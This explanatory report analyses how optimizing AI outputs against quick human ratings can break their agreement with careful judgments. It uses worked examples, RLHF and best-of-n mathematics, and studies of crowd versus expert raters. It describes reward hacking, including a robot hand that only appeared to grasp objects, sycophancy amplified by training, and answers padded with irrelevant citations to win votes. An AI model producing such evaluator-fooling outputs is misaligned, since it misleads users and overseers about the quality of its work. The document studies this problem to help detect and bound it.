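# Why agreement between fast and slow human judgments breaks down when outputs are optimized against fast raters

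## Fast judgments, slow judgments and what it means to optimize against a rater

Developers often train AI systems on ratings that people give quickly. An annotator reads two answers and picks the better one, or a user taps a heart under a reply, and training then makes the system more likely to produce whatever earned approval. This practice relies on the assumption that quick ratings mostly agree with what the raters would conclude after careful study. Researchers usually test this assumption on work that nobody has shaped to please the raters. The agreement may break down once a system has been trained to produce what the raters like.

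In an early example, OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which clip came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the method, reports that the robot instead learned to position its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

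The fast judgment in this case was an evaluator's choice between two clips. The accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), used clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. The slow judgment is the one the same evaluator would give after looking at the scene from the side, or after checking whether the object rose when the hand did. The optimization was reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, which shifted the robot's behavior toward movements that won comparisons. The robot could learn to hover in the line of sight without any intent to deceive, because hovering won approval and is presumably easier to stumble on than a grasp. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators estimate depth and made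 their fast judgments more accurate.

### Telling fast from slow

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) defines a fast judgment as one most people can make easily in roughly 30 seconds or less. Slow judgments may involve lengthy reasoning, research, experiments and discussion with other people. Raters of AI output often have a little longer than 30 seconds, so in this report a fast judgment is a rating a person gives after seconds or a few minutes, without research, and a fast rater is someone who gives one. A slow judgment is the rating the same person, or a careful expert, would give after long thought, research and discussion.

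The distinction resembles the one psychologists draw between System 1, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2, which is effortful. But Evans and colleagues classify judgments by how long they take and whether they use outside information, regardless of the mental process involved. A mathematician who spots an algebra slip in ten seconds has made a fast judgment, even though she reasoned analytically. This definition is also practical, because an experimenter can limit a rater's time and access to a search engine but can't control which mental process the rater uses.

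Defined this way, speed is a matter of degree. Evans's slides from the same project, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, use h(x; t) for a person's guess about question x after time t, and h\*(x) for that person's judgment after long deliberation, such as five days. In the slides' example, Alice considers Mitt Romney's claim that he cut the size of government in Massachusetts. She gives it a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after 320 seconds, 25% after 540 seconds and 0% in the end.

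Even h\* is not the truth. Evans notes that some of the expert verdicts used as slow labels are wrong, and that many slow judgments concern preferences, which are neither true nor false. Careful judges also disagree. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts in the relevant occupation spent over an hour on average grading each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time.

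Evans and colleagues give the example of a student looking for video lectures. A recommender system can rely on clicks and likes, which mostly reflect fast judgments, but the student would prefer the opinion of someone who had checked the lecture's facts by tracking down its sources. If the lecture is inaudible or off-topic, fast and slow judgments agree, because anyone notices the problem within seconds and research would not change the verdict. A fluent lecture full of errors does well on fast judgment and badly on slow judgment. The two can therefore agree across most of a catalogue, as long as most bad lectures are bad in obvious ways.

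### Why developers use fast labels

Fast judgments are used mainly because slow ones cost much more. Ought, a research organization, estimates on its *Predicting Slow Judgments* project page that a single slow judgment could take five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of their quick comparisons took about five hours in total, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At five hours each, 5,000 slow labels would take 25,000 hours and cost about $180,000 at the same wage, and people who can fact-check a specialist lecture usually earn more than that.

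Even fast labels are expensive in large numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, first released in 2025) describes a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as small. Developers also have reason to prefer labels that arrive within weeks, since ratings of their current model's output are more useful for training than ratings of older or unrelated models.

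The other reason is that fast judgments are far more plentiful than slow ones. Evans and colleagues point out that platforms such as YouTube and Reddit hold vast records of what people click, share and like, and that these fast judgments are essentially free. Arena, whose site lets users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one, reported in June 2026 that it had collected more than 82 million votes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that users left a heart on only about 0.1% of the company's chatbot messages, which was still enough to build a training set of one million examples.

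### Optimizing against a rater

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a system generates three kinds of lectures, and people rate each lecture from 1 to 10, once quickly and once after careful checking.

| Kind of lecture | Share of output | Fast rating | Slow rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Clear and accurate | 58% | 7 | 7 |
| Polished but wrong | 2% | 9 | 2 |

The shares are the system's base distribution, which gives the probability of each output before any optimization against the raters. Lectures drawn from this distribution are natural outputs, meaning that nobody has selected them, or trained the system, to score well with these raters.

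Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings move together. It is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. In this catalogue the correlation between fast and slow ratings is 0.92, so fast–slow agreement is very high. The polished but wrong lectures are too rare to lower it much.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating, without changing the system itself. Here the fast rating is the proxy, the measure optimized in place of the one that matters. The next table shows the average result for several values of n. Its last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how much the distribution of kept lectures differs from the base distribution.

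| Lectures drawn (n) | Average fast rating | Average slow rating | Share polished but wrong | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 2% | 0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 8% | 0.43 |
| 16 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 28% | 0.89 |
| 64 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 73% | 2.40 |

The gain up to n = 4 is real because it comes from discarding inaudible lectures, which both judgments rate badly. Beyond that point few inaudible lectures remain, so the fast rating can rise further only through lectures that are polished and wrong. This later stage, in which the proxy still rises while the quantity it stands for falls, is called overoptimization.

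The outcome depends on how fast raters score the polished but wrong lectures, even though those scores barely affect the correlation. If fast raters had given these lectures a 6 instead of a 9, best-of-n would have passed over them whenever an accurate lecture was available, and the average slow rating would have climbed toward 7 and stayed there. The correlation in the original catalogue would have been 0.97 instead of 0.92.

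KL divergence has an exact definition. Write Q(x) for the probability of output x in the base distribution and P(x) for its probability after optimization. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outputs and the logarithm is natural. At n = 64 the polished but wrong lectures have gone from 2% of the output to 73%, a ratio of about 36. The logarithm of 36 is about 3.6, and weighting it by 0.73 gives 2.61. The accurate lectures have dropped from 58% to 27% and contribute −0.21, for a total of 2.40. Because of the logarithm, rare outputs are never very far away: a system that produced nothing but polished, wrong lectures would have a divergence of only 3.9.

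For best-of-n, researchers often estimate the KL divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.17 at n = 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be much lower, and gives a case in which it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's estimate grows without limit as n increases. Because so many lectures tie in the lecture example, the formula overestimates the divergence there too, but by less.

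Large-scale training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers build a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings and then stands in for the raters. Christiano and colleagues fitted theirs to pairwise choices. The model gives each clip a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

If clip 1 scores one point higher than clip 2, the formula predicts that a person will choose it 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, the prediction is 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues estimated that learning a reward model this way reduced the human feedback they needed by roughly three orders of magnitude.

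A reward model also makes errors of its own. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their system for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally over and over. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and people were no longer correcting it by rating new play. Because such a failure isn't evidence that fast raters are easy to fool, experiments on optimized outputs have to separate the raters' mistakes from the reward model's.

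Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts these parts together. As Lambert lays it out, developers first train a language model to follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the last step they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

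average reward − β · KL(P‖Q),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the lecture example, take the fast rating as the reward. Accurate lectures outnumber polished, wrong ones by 29 to 1 in the base distribution. With β = 1 the ratio shrinks to about 4 to 1, and with β = 0.5 the wrong lectures outnumber the accurate ones by nearly 2 to 1. A weaker penalty allows more optimization pressure, the term for how far selection or training has moved outputs from the base distribution toward high fast ratings.

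RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it beside training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Fast human judgment matters most in areas such as tone, helpfulness and advice, where no program can determine which answer is better.

### The claim that agreement breaks down

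Evans presented an early version of the claim in the project slides, which Ought dates to a workshop at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Evans starts with an agent that takes whichever action people would approve of most after slow judgment. The agent could instead optimize signals that are easier to obtain, such as quick human judgments, advertising revenue and stock prices. These correlate with slow judgments, so optimizing them "might initially do well for slow judgments" but "will ultimately diverge". Evans adds the word "mis-alignment" and offers no proof or experiment.

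The idea is related to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is worded more cautiously about the early success, which "might" happen, than about the later failure, which "will". Lambert makes a similarly strong claim about failure, calling overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, but because a learned model supplies the reward rather than because raters are hasty.

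As a claim about fast raters, it depends on three steps:

1. Researchers measure fast–slow agreement on natural outputs. A correlation describes the mix of items it came from. In the lecture example it is 0.92 for the original catalogue and practically −1 among the lectures that best-of-64 keeps, since each of those is either accurate with a fast rating of 7 or wrong with a fast rating of 9. Meta's work with heart reactions shows the same habit of measurement one level down. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's scores and users' actual rate of hearts, across ten chatbot versions that nobody had directly optimized for hearts; heavier optimization could produce replies that kept ending in "Bye! Sending Love!"

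2. Optimization changes which outputs occur. For best-of-n and RLHF this follows from the arithmetic, and only the amount is in doubt. A small n or a strong penalty keeps outputs near the base distribution, where the measured agreement is still a fair guide.

3. The new outputs include some that fool fast raters. This step needs evidence about people. It is not enough that misleading outputs exist somewhere. The system has to be able to reach them, and fast raters have to score them above good work, as they did with the robot hand until OpenAI drew its white lines.

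## What studies of fast–slow agreement measured

To measure fast–slow agreement directly, researchers need a fast and a slow judgment from the same person about the same item. Evans and colleagues looked for such data and found none. Collections of film reviews, peer-review scores and legal verdicts contained careful judgments but no quick ones, so the team built its own dataset around two tasks with known answers.

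### Estimates and political claims

In the Fermi task, participants judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They could calculate but not look anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The verdicts of PolitiFact's fact-checkers served as the correct answers. In both tasks, participants gave a probability and tried to minimize the squared difference between it and the answer (1 for true, 0 for false).

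Participants had 15 seconds to make a fast judgment on each Fermi question, another 60 seconds to revise it and another 180 seconds to make a slow one. The Politifact periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A slow Fermi judgment took at most four and a quarter minutes and involved no research, so it was closer to a second fast judgment than to the judgment of someone who has studied the question. The team collected 18,577 Fermi judgments from 619 people and 7,974 Politifact judgments from 594, mostly volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities.

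Evans and colleagues plotted each slow judgment against the same person's fast judgment. Many fast judgments were at 50% and moved toward 0% or 100% with more time, while confident fast judgments were less likely to change. Much of the change therefore came from people who started with no opinion and formed one.

An earlier pilot, which Evans describes in the project slides, measured how often paid participants switched from one side of 50% to the other between one period and the next. It used four time limits, from 5 to 320 seconds for Fermi and from 20 to 540 seconds for Politifact. On Politifact, participants switched sides 12% of the time in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. On Fermi, the rates were 13%, 13% and 6%.

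With more time, average accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest on Fermi, and from 56% to 65% on Politifact, where guessing would score about 50%. But participants also grew more confident, and on Politifact their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, tended to rise with time on these political statements even though more answers were right. Even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

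### Predicting the slow judgment

The main purpose of the 2018 dataset was to test whether algorithms could predict slow judgments from a training set made up mostly of fast ones. Evans and colleagues simulated a shortage of slow labels by hiding some of them. In the most extreme version, only about 3% of the training examples kept their slow judgment. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

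| Prediction method | Politifact, all labels | Politifact, few slow labels | Fermi, all labels | Fermi, few slow labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Hierarchical linear regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Collaborative filtering (matrix factorization) | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Collaborative filtering (nearest neighbors) | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
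| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Predict the correct answer with certainty | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

Collaborative filtering, which recommends films by finding viewers with similar tastes, was of little use here because the team could hardly distinguish differences between participants from noise. The regression pooled everyone's judgments of a question, ignoring who made them and what the question was, and did about as well or better. With all the labels, its error was 29% lower than that of a constant 50% guess on Fermi and 10% lower on Politifact. With few slow labels, the reductions were 17% and 7%. Fast judgments therefore carried some usable information about slow ones, though not a great deal.

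The last row of the table also measures how accurate the slow judgments were. It shows the error of a method that always predicts the correct answer, which is the average squared gap between people's slow judgments and the truth. Answering 50% to everything would give 0.25, and the slow Politifact judgments were only slightly better, at 0.242. A fast judgment that matches a slow judgment this inaccurate may still be a poor guide to what the fact-checkers concluded.

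### Why the data held so few misleading items

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset had failed as a testing ground. Slow judgments were more accurate on average, but fast and slow judgments were "too similar". Participants were also rarely anti-correlated with the truth, and their slow judgments of true statements generally fell between 60% and 100%. Some questions did mislead people. The team labeled a question counter-intuitive when its average squared error exceeded 0.25, which can only happen if confident wrong answers outweigh the right ones. Their remedy was to choose tasks that require more thinking and research.

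Harder tasks would have widened the gap between fast and slow judgments, but they would not have tested what happens under optimization. Nobody had picked the questions for their power to fool these participants. The script that generates Fermi questions in Ought's code repository for the project receives no feedback about which ones people get wrong. A slide summary of the study, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, lists among its limitations that the task was true-or-false classification rather than reinforcement learning. No system in the study was producing statements, so none could learn to produce more convincing ones. A sample of a few thousand items would also probably miss any type of output that makes up a millionth of what a system could write.

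To test for the breakdown, researchers would also have had to search for false statements that participants believed after 30 seconds, and then measure fast–slow agreement again on those statements.

The political statements come a little closer to such a test than the Fermi questions do. Politicians write their claims to persuade, often for listeners who will decide in seconds, and they presumably repeat the lines that work. The statements are therefore only partly "natural", because they have already been through some selection against fast human judgment, though not against these particular participants. Persuasive wording may be one reason why extra time raised accuracy by only 9 percentage points on Politifact, compared with 20 on Fermi. Political claims may also just be harder to check in nine minutes, and the pilot can't separate the two explanations. People's ratings of political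 claims still carry some information about accuracy. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowdworkers' combined ratings of PolitiFact statements rise with the fact-checkers' verdicts.

### Crowds and careful raters on model outputs

Studies of language models usually compare a crowd with experts instead of asking the same person twice, so they confound differences in time with differences in knowledge and effort.

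*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper behind the voting site, compared ordinary users' votes with the judgments of graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each of 160 pairs of answers and used a search engine to verify the facts. Users agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time. The students agreed with each other 90% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo faced a much weaker model and 79% of the time when it faced a closer rival. The paper attributes most of the gap between user–student and student–student agreement to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of users' votes against the much weaker model and 87% to 89% of the students'.

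Agreement looks better once researchers average over many votes. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, users and experts agreed on 72% of individual comparisons, excluding ties, while experts agreed with each other on 77%. The overall model scores from the two groups' votes correlated at 0.88. Leaderboards can therefore correlate highly even when raters often disagree about individual answers, and training on human ratings uses those individual judgments.

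Disagreement among careful raters, as in *GDPval*, also limits how well any fast rater could match them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts spent 45 to 50 minutes ranking three research reports at a time, with ties allowed, and agreed only 55% of the time.

### Errors that a confident tone hides

Average agreement doesn't show which mistakes fast raters make. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of model outputs and another mark specific errors in them. Refusals to answer lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors lowered them much less, perhaps because they take more work to check.

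The researchers then instructed the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors overall, and did so by more when the answer sounded assertive. They could show the opposite bias with cautious answers, reporting more factual errors than in ordinary answers when the careful check found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, although better answers may just sound more confident. The careful labels may also be biased, because the people who made them already had a hypothesis about the result.

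One line of instruction was enough to change the tone, so optimization could easily lead a system to exploit this bias. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality rating. They treat this as preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) controlled the errors more tightly. They had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions and edited the results by hand. One flawed answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Crowdworkers and a team of experts then compared answers in pairs. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, where a larger gap means a more reliable win.

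| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

By these ratings, the crowd would prefer the long correct answer to the long one with major errors about 59% of the time, and the experts about 83%. The crowd would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one in 58% of comparisons, whereas the experts would choose the short correct one in 69%. The experts took only about two minutes per comparison, so diligence or knowledge probably explains more of the difference than time does. They also judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, which makes their ratings less precise.

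### Citations as a test case

More recent work examines citations, which can look like evidence of care. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. They fitted the kind of pairwise formula that reward models use, with added terms for features of the answers. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tend to win votes. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim next to them and 0.273 for citations that were irrelevant to it. Users seemed to reward citations almost regardless of what they contained. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that its evaluators also tended to judge dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible.

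Trained researchers voted differently in *SciArena* (2025), which recruited 102 of them, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour's training before they compared answers to scientific questions. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena votes, adjusting for the length and content of the answers, and found that researchers preferred a wider variety of sources but fewer citations in total.

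Padding an answer with irrelevant references is therefore a plausible way to win over casual voters while losing careful ones. But the comparison is imperfect, because *SciArena* also used different questions and stripped out decorative formatting. Miroyan and colleagues also stress that their analysis is correlational, so people who like thorough answers may be voting for some other quality that comes with the citations.

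### Separating time from expertise

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) controlled how much time participants had in order to isolate its effect. Participants with sufficient time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. Still, those with sufficient time and no access to a language model averaged only 44.3% on trustworthiness.

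Recording only how long raters take can mislead. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of paired answers so that annotators had to reveal it with the mouse, and so recorded what they read. Annotators tended to agree less when they read for longer, probably because close decisions take more time, but they tended to agree more when they reread an answer. They also tended to skip the later parts of answers, so an error near the end is more likely to be missed.

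Some disagreements between crowds and experts might persist no matter how much extra time the crowds had. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a study of how people judge AI fiction, found that one group, made up largely of lay readers, prioritized readability and rich vocabulary. That preference may reflect their settled taste rather than a rushed judgment.

Studies of unoptimized outputs can show how often fast and careful raters agree about models' existing answers, and they can expose biases in how those answers are judged. But answers in *Search Arena* averaged around six or seven citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with more votes within that range. A system trained to win those votes could produce answers with sixty irrelevant citations, and the existing data can't show whether users would be impressed by them or find them absurd.

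## What a measured correlation predicts as optimization increases

A correlation measured on natural outputs predicts how the slow ratings will change during the first small step of optimization. Later steps can depend on outputs that were too rare to affect the correlation, as in the lecture example. In an example with a continuous range of ratings, we can follow the whole process and work out what a correlation guarantees.

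In this example, F is an output's fast rating and S is its slow rating, on a scale where the average output scores about 0. For the 99.9% of outputs that are ordinary, S is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and F equals S plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.5. The other 0.1% are misleading, with F = 5 and S = −5. The correlation between F and S is 0.85 across all outputs and 0.89 among the ordinary ones.

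### The covariance identity

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation.

With the fast rating as the reward and λ in place of 1/β, the ideal result of RLHF is the distribution

P_λ(x) = Q(x) · e^(λF(x)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ Q(x) · e^(λF(x)).

At λ = 0 this is the base distribution, and a larger λ means more optimization pressure. The average slow rating is

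E_λ[S] = Σ Q(x) · S(x) · e^(λF(x)) / Z(λ).

To see how this average changes with λ, differentiate it with the quotient rule. Differentiating e^(λF) brings down a factor of F, so the numerator contributes E_λ[FS] and the denominator contributes E_λ[F] · E_λ[S]. The result is

d/dλ E_λ[S] = E_λ[FS] − E_λ[F] · E_λ[S] = Cov_λ(F, S).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded feature of an output and use it to study how training changes a model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. The subscript λ means that the slope depends on the covariance among the outputs the system produces at that point in the optimization, which may differ from the covariance among natural outputs.

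At λ = 0 the two are the same, and the slope is the measured correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. A positive correlation on natural outputs therefore guarantees that weak enough optimization will raise the average slow rating, even if further optimization lowers it. Replacing S with F in the identity shows that the average fast rating initially rises at a rate of Var(F), so each point gained in average F initially raises average S by Cov(F, S) / Var(F) points. In the example that is 0.97 / 1.27, or about 0.76.

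After the first step, optimization changes the mix of outputs, and so changes the covariance. The average slow rating rises while the covariance is positive and falls once it is negative. At λ = 0.5, misleading outputs make up 1% of what the system produces, and the covariance has dropped from 0.97 to 0.74. At λ = 0.86, they make up 4.4%, enough to bring the covariance to zero, and the average slow rating peaks at 0.60. At λ = 1.5, they make up 31%, and the average slow rating is −0.5, lower than before optimization.

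Shapira and colleagues also give an exact formula for the total change:

E_λ[S] − E₀[S] = Cov₀(S, e^(λF)) / Z(λ).

In principle, a researcher could predict the whole curve without optimizing anything, by measuring the covariance of S with e^(λF), rather than with F, among natural outputs. At λ = 1.5, e^(λF) is about 1,800 for a misleading output and averages about 4 for an ordinary one, so each misleading output has about the same weight as 440 ordinary ones. An estimate from a sample with no misleading outputs would have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, where a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the effect under strong optimization.

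They also tested whether a measurement made in advance predicts the direction of change. They took prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n selection made agreement with the user's mistake more common on those prompts and less common on the prompts where correcting responses had scored higher. The test used reward models rather than human raters, and the researchers instructed the model to produce both kinds of response, so the sample contained plenty of each, which a sample of natural outputs might not.

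### When slow ratings keep rising

If F and S are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve, their covariance stays the same as optimization increases, because multiplying their joint distribution by e^(λF) shifts its center without changing its shape. The average of F rises by λσ_F² and the average of S by λρσ_Fσ_S, where σ_F and σ_S are the standard deviations and ρ is the correlation.

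The KL divergence equals λ times the average of F minus log Z(λ). If F starts with a mean of 0, this comes to

λ²σ_F² − λ²σ_F²/2 = λ²σ_F²/2.

So λσ_F equals √(2·KL), and

gain in S = ρ · σ_S · √(2·KL).

Under this formula, the average slow rating rises without limit, but doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence. Without its misleading outputs, the example would fit the formula with ρ = 0.89 and σ_S = 1, so a KL divergence of 2 would raise the average slow rating by 1.8.

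Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that σ√(2·KL) is also the most that any optimization method can raise the average score, provided that extreme scores are no more common under the base distribution than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the normal case, optimizing F directly raises F by this maximum and raises S by ρ times as much as optimizing S directly would, if developers could do that.

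OpenAI reports in a post on Goodhart's law that, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of around 10 before the true objective started to fall. In the normal formula, that corresponds to a gain of 4.5 standard deviations in F. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence.

The normal case is a counterexample to the claim in Evans's slides that optimized signals must ultimately diverge from slow judgment, if diverging means that slow judgments get worse. The gap between F and S still grows, because selection favors outputs whose fast ratings are too high by chance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Someone who relied on the fast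 ratings would overestimate how good the outputs are, but optimization would still have improved them.

A researcher can't tell from a correlation whether the normal case applies. The two versions of the example have similar correlations, 0.89 and 0.85, but slow ratings rise without limit in one and collapse in the other.

### The example under best-of-n

Best-of-n reweights outputs by rank. If an output's fast rating beats a share u of natural outputs, best-of-n makes that output n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before. With n = 64, the top-rated output becomes 64 times as likely, while an output at the median is almost never selected. Since u^(n−1) equals e^((n−1)·log u), best-of-n is also an exponential reweighting, with log u in place of F and n − 1 in place of λ. The covariance identity therefore still applies, and the average slow rating peaks at the n where S has zero covariance with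 log u among the selected outputs.

Only about four ordinary outputs in a million score above 5, so for n up to about 1,000, the chance that best-of-n returns a misleading output is close to the chance of drawing at least one. The table gives the averages, and its last column shows what the average slow rating would be without misleading outputs.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Share misleading | Average F | Average S | Average S with no misleading outputs |
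|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 256 | 23% | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.5 | −2.1 | 2.9 |

The average slow rating peaks at 1.67, at about n = 50, and returns to its starting level at about n = 430. Up to n = 16, the misleading outputs lower the average slow rating by only 0.1 points, so an experimenter who stopped there would have little reason to suspect a problem. The fast ratings don't reveal this problem at any stage, and between n = 64 and n = 1,000 they rise faster than they would have without the misleading outputs.

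Even with the same raters, outputs and correlation, the optimization method affects how far the average slow rating rises before it declines. In this example, best-of-n peaks at 1.67, at a KL divergence of about 2.9, while reweighting by e^(λF) peaks at only 0.60, at a divergence of about 0.56. The difference comes from how much each method favors misleading outputs over very good ordinary ones. Best-of-n selects by rank, and an ordinary output with a fast rating of 3 already beats 99.6% of natural outputs, so a misleading output has only a slight advantage over it. Exponential reweighting counts the full two-point difference in their fast ratings.

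### What a correlation guarantees

A researcher who knows the correlation r between F and S on natural outputs, but nothing else about how they are related, can still put a lower bound on the slow ratings.

Measure both ratings in standard deviations from their natural averages, and call the results f and s. Linear regression splits s into a part that f predicts and an error e:

s = r · f + √(1 − r²) · e.

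On natural outputs, e has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with f. After optimization, the average of s is r times the gain in f plus √(1 − r²) times the new average of e. The next step is to find how far optimization can lower the average of e.

Let w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) be the factor by which optimization has multiplied the probability of output x. Because e averages 0 on natural outputs, its average after optimization equals the natural average of (w − 1) · e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product cannot be larger, in either direction, than the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of e is 1. The average square of w − 1 is a standard measure of distance from the base distribution, the chi-squared divergence or χ². Therefore

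gain in S ≥ r × gain in F − √((1 − r²) · χ²),

with both gains in standard deviations.

The χ² divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when rare outputs become common, because it depends on the ratio w and not on its logarithm. If a system produced only the misleading outputs in the example, its KL divergence would be 6.9 and its χ² divergence 999. For best-of-n, averaging the square of n · u^(n−1) over all u from 0 to 1 gives n²/(2n − 1), so

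χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

Mroueh derives the same expression, written as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and shows that it is an upper limit on χ² when outputs can tie. Overestimating χ² makes the guarantee looser but still valid.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a stronger guarantee by splitting f into a part that s predicts and an error, instead of the other way around:

gain in S ≥ (1/r) × (gain in F − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

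Whenever this is positive, it is larger than the simpler bound. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and find the exact worst case:

gain in S ≥ r × gain in F − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (gain in F)²).

The bound improves because e is uncorrelated with f, so the part of the reweighting that simply favors high fast ratings can't change the average of e. Only the rest of χ² can do so. This is the best bound possible using r alone, because for any optimized distribution, some pattern of slow ratings is consistent with r and meets the bound exactly.

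Applied to the example under best-of-n, the three bounds give the following. All gains are in standard deviations.

| n | Gain in F | χ² | Simple bound | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Actual gain in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.79 | 7.3 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 1.46 |
| 64 | 2.45 | 31.3 | −0.83 | −0.55 | −0.54 | 1.64 |
| 256 | 3.16 | 127.3 | −3.19 | −3.20 | −2.95 | 0.82 |

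The simple bound is barely positive at n = 16 and stops being positive after about n = 21. The two stronger bounds stay positive until about n = 36. They always stop being positive at the same point, because each is positive exactly when the gain in F exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²). Slow ratings in the example keep improving until about n = 50, so the bounds stop guaranteeing improvement shortly before slow ratings start to fall.

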